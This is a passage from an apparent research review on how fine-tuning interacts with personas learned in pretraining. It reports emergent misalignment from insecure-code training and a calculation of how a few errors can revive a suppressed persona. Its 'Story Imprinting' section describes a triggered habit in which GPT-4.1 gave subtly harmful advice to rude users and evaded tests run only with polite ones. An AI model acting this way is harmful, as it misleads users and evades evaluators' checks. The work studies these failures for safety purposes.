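The change was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on 120 secure ones, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Training on insecure code had not removed the helpful persona, just as the original tuning had not removed the malicious one. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the coding habit was partly separate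 from the persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the personas come from pretraining, but it does not show that a model trained without those stories would lack the personas.

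Other evidence counts against the strict view that tuning adds nothing. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features specific to tuned models. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total, but they often concerned behaviour that tuning aims at, such as refusing requests and responding to false information. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, without the dialogue format. The model changed the subject every time, although the Assistant does not appear in such a document. As with the coin toss, the Assistant's traits may have spread to other text the model writes.

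### How three errors could undo tuning

The careful and careless authors from the earlier example show how a persona that tuning has made rare could come back. Careless authors get half of their answers wrong and careful ones 5%, so each error multiplies the odds of a careless author by 0.5/0.05, or 10. After *k* errors in a row, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid k \text{ errors})}{P(\text{careful} \mid k \text{ errors})} = \frac{P(\text{careless})}{P(\text{careful})} \times 10^k$$

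Suppose tuning cuts the share of careless authors from 10% to 0.1%. The odds of a careless author fall from 1:9 to 1:999. Three errors multiply those odds by 1,000, which brings them back to about even.

| Errors in a row | Chance of a careless author after tuning | Chance that the tuned model's next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 28% |
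| 4 | 91% | 46% |

Tuning still helps a lot in this example because it makes such runs of errors rare. The untuned model would begin about one conversation in 80 with three wrong answers, and the tuned model about one in 4,000. But errors have many chances to accumulate in a long conversation, and a user can paste in a dialogue that already contains them. A developer who tested only the first answer would measure a 5% error rate and would not see how the model behaves after the third mistake.

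The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of author, that an author's errors are independent, and that the author stays the same throughout. Above all, it assumes that tuning changed only the share of careless authors. Tuning could instead make each error weaker evidence of a careless author. If each error only doubled the odds, three errors would raise the chance of a careless author from 0.1% to 0.8%. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested may be an example, since they were equally accurate however many wrong answers their context contained.

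Another problem is that if tuning counted evidence as the formula does, unwanted personas would be almost impossible to bring back. In the example, a correct answer is 1.9 times as likely from a careful author as from a careless one, so eight correct answers would reduce the careless author's share from 10% to below 0.1%. After a thousand correct answers, it would take about 280 errors to return to even odds, and developers use far more than a thousand examples.

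The experiments by Wang and colleagues show that tuning doesn't give every example equal weight, since 120 secure programs outweighed 6,000 insecure ones. A short run of recent training seems to have much more effect than its size suggests, which makes tuned behaviour easier both to repair and to spoil. The odds therefore help explain how a rare behaviour can return, but a developer can't use them to work out how many errors would bring it back in a real chatbot.

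*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its formal framework, that tuning cannot rule out a behaviour in every context if it only makes that behaviour less likely.

### Quirks that fit no known persona

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is a harder test of the idea that a model's repertoire is fixed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on short invented stories about people, in which certain kinds of characters had an unusual habit. They checked whether the Assistant showed the same habit in ordinary conversations.

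In one set of 6,000 stories, a knowledgeable person advised someone. In some, the person being advised became insulting, and the adviser started giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The researchers then had another model ask GPT-4.1 for advice on subjects not in the stories, in 720 conversations for each kind of user.

| Training of GPT-4.1 | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
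|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless stories and 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

A developer who tested the last model only with polite users would have found nothing wrong. The persona account can explain this result, because fiction contains many people who take revenge for an insult.

That explanation is harder to reconcile with another experiment, which used 4,000 stories about helpful characters and 4,000 about dismissive ones. In half of the stories of each kind, someone told the character not to do something. The helpful characters then began to talk about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the subjects swapped, to make sure that neither was easier to learn. After training, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations that contained the trigger,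 and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed.

Pretraining probably had not taught the model a persona who responds to "don't" with facts about bees, so fine-tuning must have created the habit and attached it to helpful speakers in general. The stories also gave no direct evidence about the Assistant, because they described other people in the third person. Fine-tuning can therefore add to what a model imitates, and the strict claim that it only changes the odds of existing personas is false.

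Much of the rest of the argument still holds. The Assistant took on habits mostly from characters who resembled it, which the researchers call the affinity effect. This suggests that the model represents the Assistant much as it represents people in stories. The model also kept the crows habit. The Assistant rarely showed it until a system prompt evoked the kind of speaker who had it, as expected if tuning makes a persona unlikely without removing it.

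The researchers attribute the results to similarity between internal states rather than a choice among characters. During training, the model learns to mention bees when it is in a certain state, such as that of a helpful speaker who has just heard "don't". A conversation that produces a similar state then leads to the same output. This explanation covers both familiar personas and invented quirks, but it predicts an outcome only if we know which states the model treats as similar.

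Which characters a model will imitate can be hard to guess. In one study, researchers wrote stories that differed only in the university named on a character's cup or clothing. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of characters from elite universities such as Stanford 50% of the time, compared with 22% for characters from less prestigious ones, even though nobody had trained the Assistant to present itself as a graduate of any university.

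A model can also learn a trait that doesn't appear in what a character says, so someone who reads only the dialogue in the training data can miss the cause of a change in behavior. Kimi-K2.6 was trained on 4,000 other stories in which advisers gave good help with spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. It then chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories.

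Real training data contains far more than stories, which could weaken the effect. When the researchers mixed their stories with other text to resemble pretraining, a base model picked up the characters' habits much less. The stories about helpful and dismissive people may also have differed in unintended ways, though this is less of a problem in the university experiment, where only the name changed.

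### Changing the repertoire in pretraining

If tuning mostly works with the personas that pretraining supplies, developers should be able to improve the assistant by changing the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Giving the models the same tuning reduced these differences but didn't eliminate them, which is consistent with this view.

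Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to add a particular persona. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the persona. Starting with 500 billion tokens of ordinary text, they had another language model insert a short first-person comment in line with the constitution into about 10% of the documents. The comments made up about 0.5% of the text. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant spoke in the same manner as the comments.

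The table shows how much better, in percentage points, the same comments worked when models received them throughout pretraining rather than only near the end.

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| More correct answers to hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

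Late comments were enough to make the models better at refusing harmful requests, but they did not improve the models' choices in the dilemmas. Leaving out harmful documents did not improve those choices either, so removing bad text was not a substitute for adding a good persona. Models this small often hedge when they write freely, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible choices instead. The results may not carry over to full replies.

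Most of the new persona's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when the fine-tuning conversations used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead of answers in the persona's manner. Pretraining had apparently added the persona to those the model could imitate, but tuning still had to connect the Assistant to it. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a given article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without the comments never cited them.

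Minder and colleagues conclude that tuning controls which persona the Assistant becomes but can't install values that the model did not learn in pretraining. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from small models and a single kind of fine-tuning. It also fits poorly with *Story Imprinting*, in which fine-tuning changed GPT-4.1's moral priorities. After stories in which characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, the model took that side in 55% of its answers, compared with 27.5% when the stories assigned universities to the two sides at random. But GPT-4.1's pretraining data must have included both positions, so fine-tuning may have changed only which one the Assistant held.

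Further training weakened the new persona even though the material was harmless. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 educational examples unrelated to safety. On one test, the models complied with about 2% of harmful requests before this training and between 20% and 60% after it. Models with early comments still did better on values but were no better protected against the rise in compliance. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%.

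Neither of the pretraining studies measured how often the models made up facts. To reduce this, developers could try the same approach by adding documents in which an AI admits it doesn't know a fact. These might make a cautious persona easier to select, but the model could not learn from them which facts it lacks.
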